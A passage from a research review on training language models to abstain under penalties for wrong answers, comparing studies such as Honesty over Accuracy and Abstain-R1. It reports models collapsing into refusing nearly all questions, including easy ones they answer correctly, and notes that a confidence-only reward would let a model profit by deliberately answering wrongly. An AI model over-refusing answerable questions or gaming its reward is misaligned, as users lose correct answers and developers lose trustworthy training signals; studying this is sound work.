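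A model could also save computation by abstaining early. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proposes a special token that the model can output at any point to end its reasoning. Doing so earns the model a fixed reward, which the developer can adjust to change how often it abstains.

### One model per penalty, or one model told the penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition mathematics, each with a different penalty. All figures in the table except the penalty are percentages.

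| Penalty in training | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 88.6 |
| 1 | 50 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 67 | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 83 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 94.0 |
| 10 | 91 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 95.8 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed almost half the wrong answers and lost less than one correct answer per 100 problems. Raising it from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 wrong answers per 100 problems but lost 19 correct ones.

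Training five copies is cumbersome, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with a randomly chosen penalty in each prompt. It abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but only by 8 points across the whole range, compared with 34 for the separate copies. A copy trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. A model that ignores the stated penalty faces 3.6 on average, and learning to act as if the penalty were always 3.6 is apparently easier than learning to use the stated one. Moon's model, trained on stated thresholds, had similar trouble with thresholds it had not seen.

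### Collapse into abstention

High penalties can lead a model to abstain on all or nearly all questions. With L = 20, a small model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on logic puzzles abstained on every puzzle. With L = 10, another abstained on 99.6 percent of medical exam questions. The second result is defensible, because the threshold for answering was 91 percent and no copy trained at a lower penalty got more than 87 percent of its answers right.

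Che and colleagues showed that training can make a model refuse questions it can answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. The penalty for wrong answers was large enough that answering every question would lose points on average. The model chose between answering and refusing with its first token. On 500 easy questions outside the training set, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates. When forced to answer, it still got 94 to 97 percent of them right.

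Training on the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. The model has a general tendency to answer that affects every question, and the penalties on hard questions weakened it. When Che and colleagues removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

Once a model has almost stopped answering, it rarely produces an answer that training could reward. If p is its probability of answering, the update to that choice is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.00002 at p = 0.00002, the level the model eventually reached. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which should counteract this change. Che and colleagues prove that the update from this penalty contains the same factor, so it shrinks too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the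 training curve appears to show improvement.

A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, also collapsed within ten updates. In a single run, it began answering again only after more than 6,000 updates.

A common training method causes another problem because it divides each reply's advantage over the group average by the spread of the group's scores. If seven of eight replies abstain and one is wrong, the wrong reply gets −√7 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the spread grows with the penalty. So a model that rarely answers learns a threshold of 0.5, even if the developer chose a penalty of 9 to set it at 0.9.

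A high penalty does not always cause collapse. In the mathematics test with L = 10, answering everything would also have lost points on average, yet the trained model answered two thirds of the problems. On the logic puzzles, abstention on easy problems under the same penalty jumped to 97 percent and then fell back to 10 percent. The difference may be that these models reasoned about each problem before deciding whether to answer, while Che and colleagues' model had to decide with its first token. Che and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested freely worded refusals.

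Their remedy is the arrangement mentioned earlier, in which the model always answers during training and reports a confidence c. The reward is 1 − (y − c)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong, plus 2 for a right answer. The squared term rewards accurate confidence, but it would be harmful alone, because a model with a 30 percent chance of being right would earn 0.79 on average by reporting 0.3 and could earn 1 by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting 0.

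With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47 to about 80 percent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. But Mohamadi and colleagues found a weakness in a similar method. When the penalty L was 10, a model trained to report confidence abstained on 55 percent of the mathematics problems, compared with 34 percent for the copy trained at that penalty. The confidence-reporting model also scored about 19 fewer points per 100 problems.

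### Sound questions that the model stops answering

Some earlier training methods caused extreme over-abstention. R-Tuning, for example, trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it cannot answer. After Wei and colleagues applied this method to factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3 percent of the answerable math problems in GSM8K, although it had solved 83 percent before training. Their own three-outcome training raised abstention on GSM8K only from 0.7 to 2.7 percent, and accuracy rose slightly.

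Mohamadi and colleagues checked which mathematics problems their models abstained on. The copy trained with a penalty of L = 1 mostly abstained on 154 problems, and the copy trained without a penalty got 34 percent of those right. With L = 10, the number of problems rose to 878, and the copy without a penalty got 75 percent right. Abstaining on these problems still makes sense if the threshold for answering is 91 percent, but a user who would accept more errors loses hundreds of correct answers.

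Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) measure this drawback most directly for unanswerable questions in *Abstain-R1*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a mix of problems, about 30 percent of them unanswerable, then tested it on answerable and unanswerable questions. The last column shows correct refusals minus false refusals.

| Version | Sound: correct | Sound: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Difference |
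|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | −9.4 |
| No unanswerable problems in training | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| False refusal scores 0 | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 46.2 |
| False refusal scores −1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 47.7 |

When training penalized false refusals no more than wrong answers, the model refused over a third of the answerable questions. Penalizing false refusals more heavily reduced that to a fifth, but correct refusals fell by almost as much. The heavier penalty mainly made the model answer more often and barely improved its ability to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

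Liang and colleagues' training raised accuracy on answerable questions from 48.8 to 57.2 percent, and they conclude that it preserves performance on those questions. But training without unanswerable problems raised accuracy to 67.5 percent, so teaching the model to refuse reduced the gain by about 10 points.

### Saying "I don't know" and finding the flaw

Ahn and colleagues trained a model to commit to either answering a question or diagnosing what is wrong with it. Liang and colleagues also wanted the model to identify the defect. One of their questions states that cos(arctan(x)) = x and asks for x² + y, without defining y. The model earns 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it explains that y is undefined. A small language model compares the explanation with a reference.

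The trained model refused 68 percent of the unanswerable questions and gave the right explanation for 55 percent. A version trained without the initial stage of learning from example replies refused almost as many, 65 percent, but explained only 8.5 percent correctly. A model can therefore learn when to say "I don't know" without learning to explain what is wrong with the question.

The rewards also conflict on sound questions that are too hard for the model. The table leaves out points for correct formatting.

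| Reply | Shi and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Three outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound question, correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sound question, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | −L |
| Sound question, "I don't know" | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Flawed question, "I don't know" | 1 | 0.3, or 1 with the right reason | Not in training |
| Flawed question, any answer | 0 | 0 | Not in training |

Under Liang and colleagues' reward, a model that is sure a question is sound but cannot solve it should guess, because admitting ignorance loses it a point. The three-outcome reward trains such a model to admit ignorance instead, but gives no credit for finding a flaw in a question.

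Training on one kind of unanswerable question carries over to others. Shi and colleagues trained only on mathematics, yet Qwen2.5-7B's refusals on SelfAware, which includes questions such as where all aliens are located, rose from 1 to 94 percent. However, they did not include answerable factual questions, so a model that learned to refuse anything unlike a mathematics problem would have scored just as well. Liang and colleagues found a smaller gain with better controls. On Abstain-QA, which they had not used in training, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30 to 40 percent, while false refusals rose from 15 to 17 percent.

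None of these studies tests whether learning to detect flawed questions also helps a model recognise sound questions it cannot answer. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Mohamadi and colleagues report testing models trained with three outcomes on deliberately flawed questions. Some carry-over to flawed questions is plausible, since a model with well-calibrated confidence should assign almost no chance of success to a question without an answer. It might then abstain correctly, but the user would not learn from "I don't know" that the question needs fixing.
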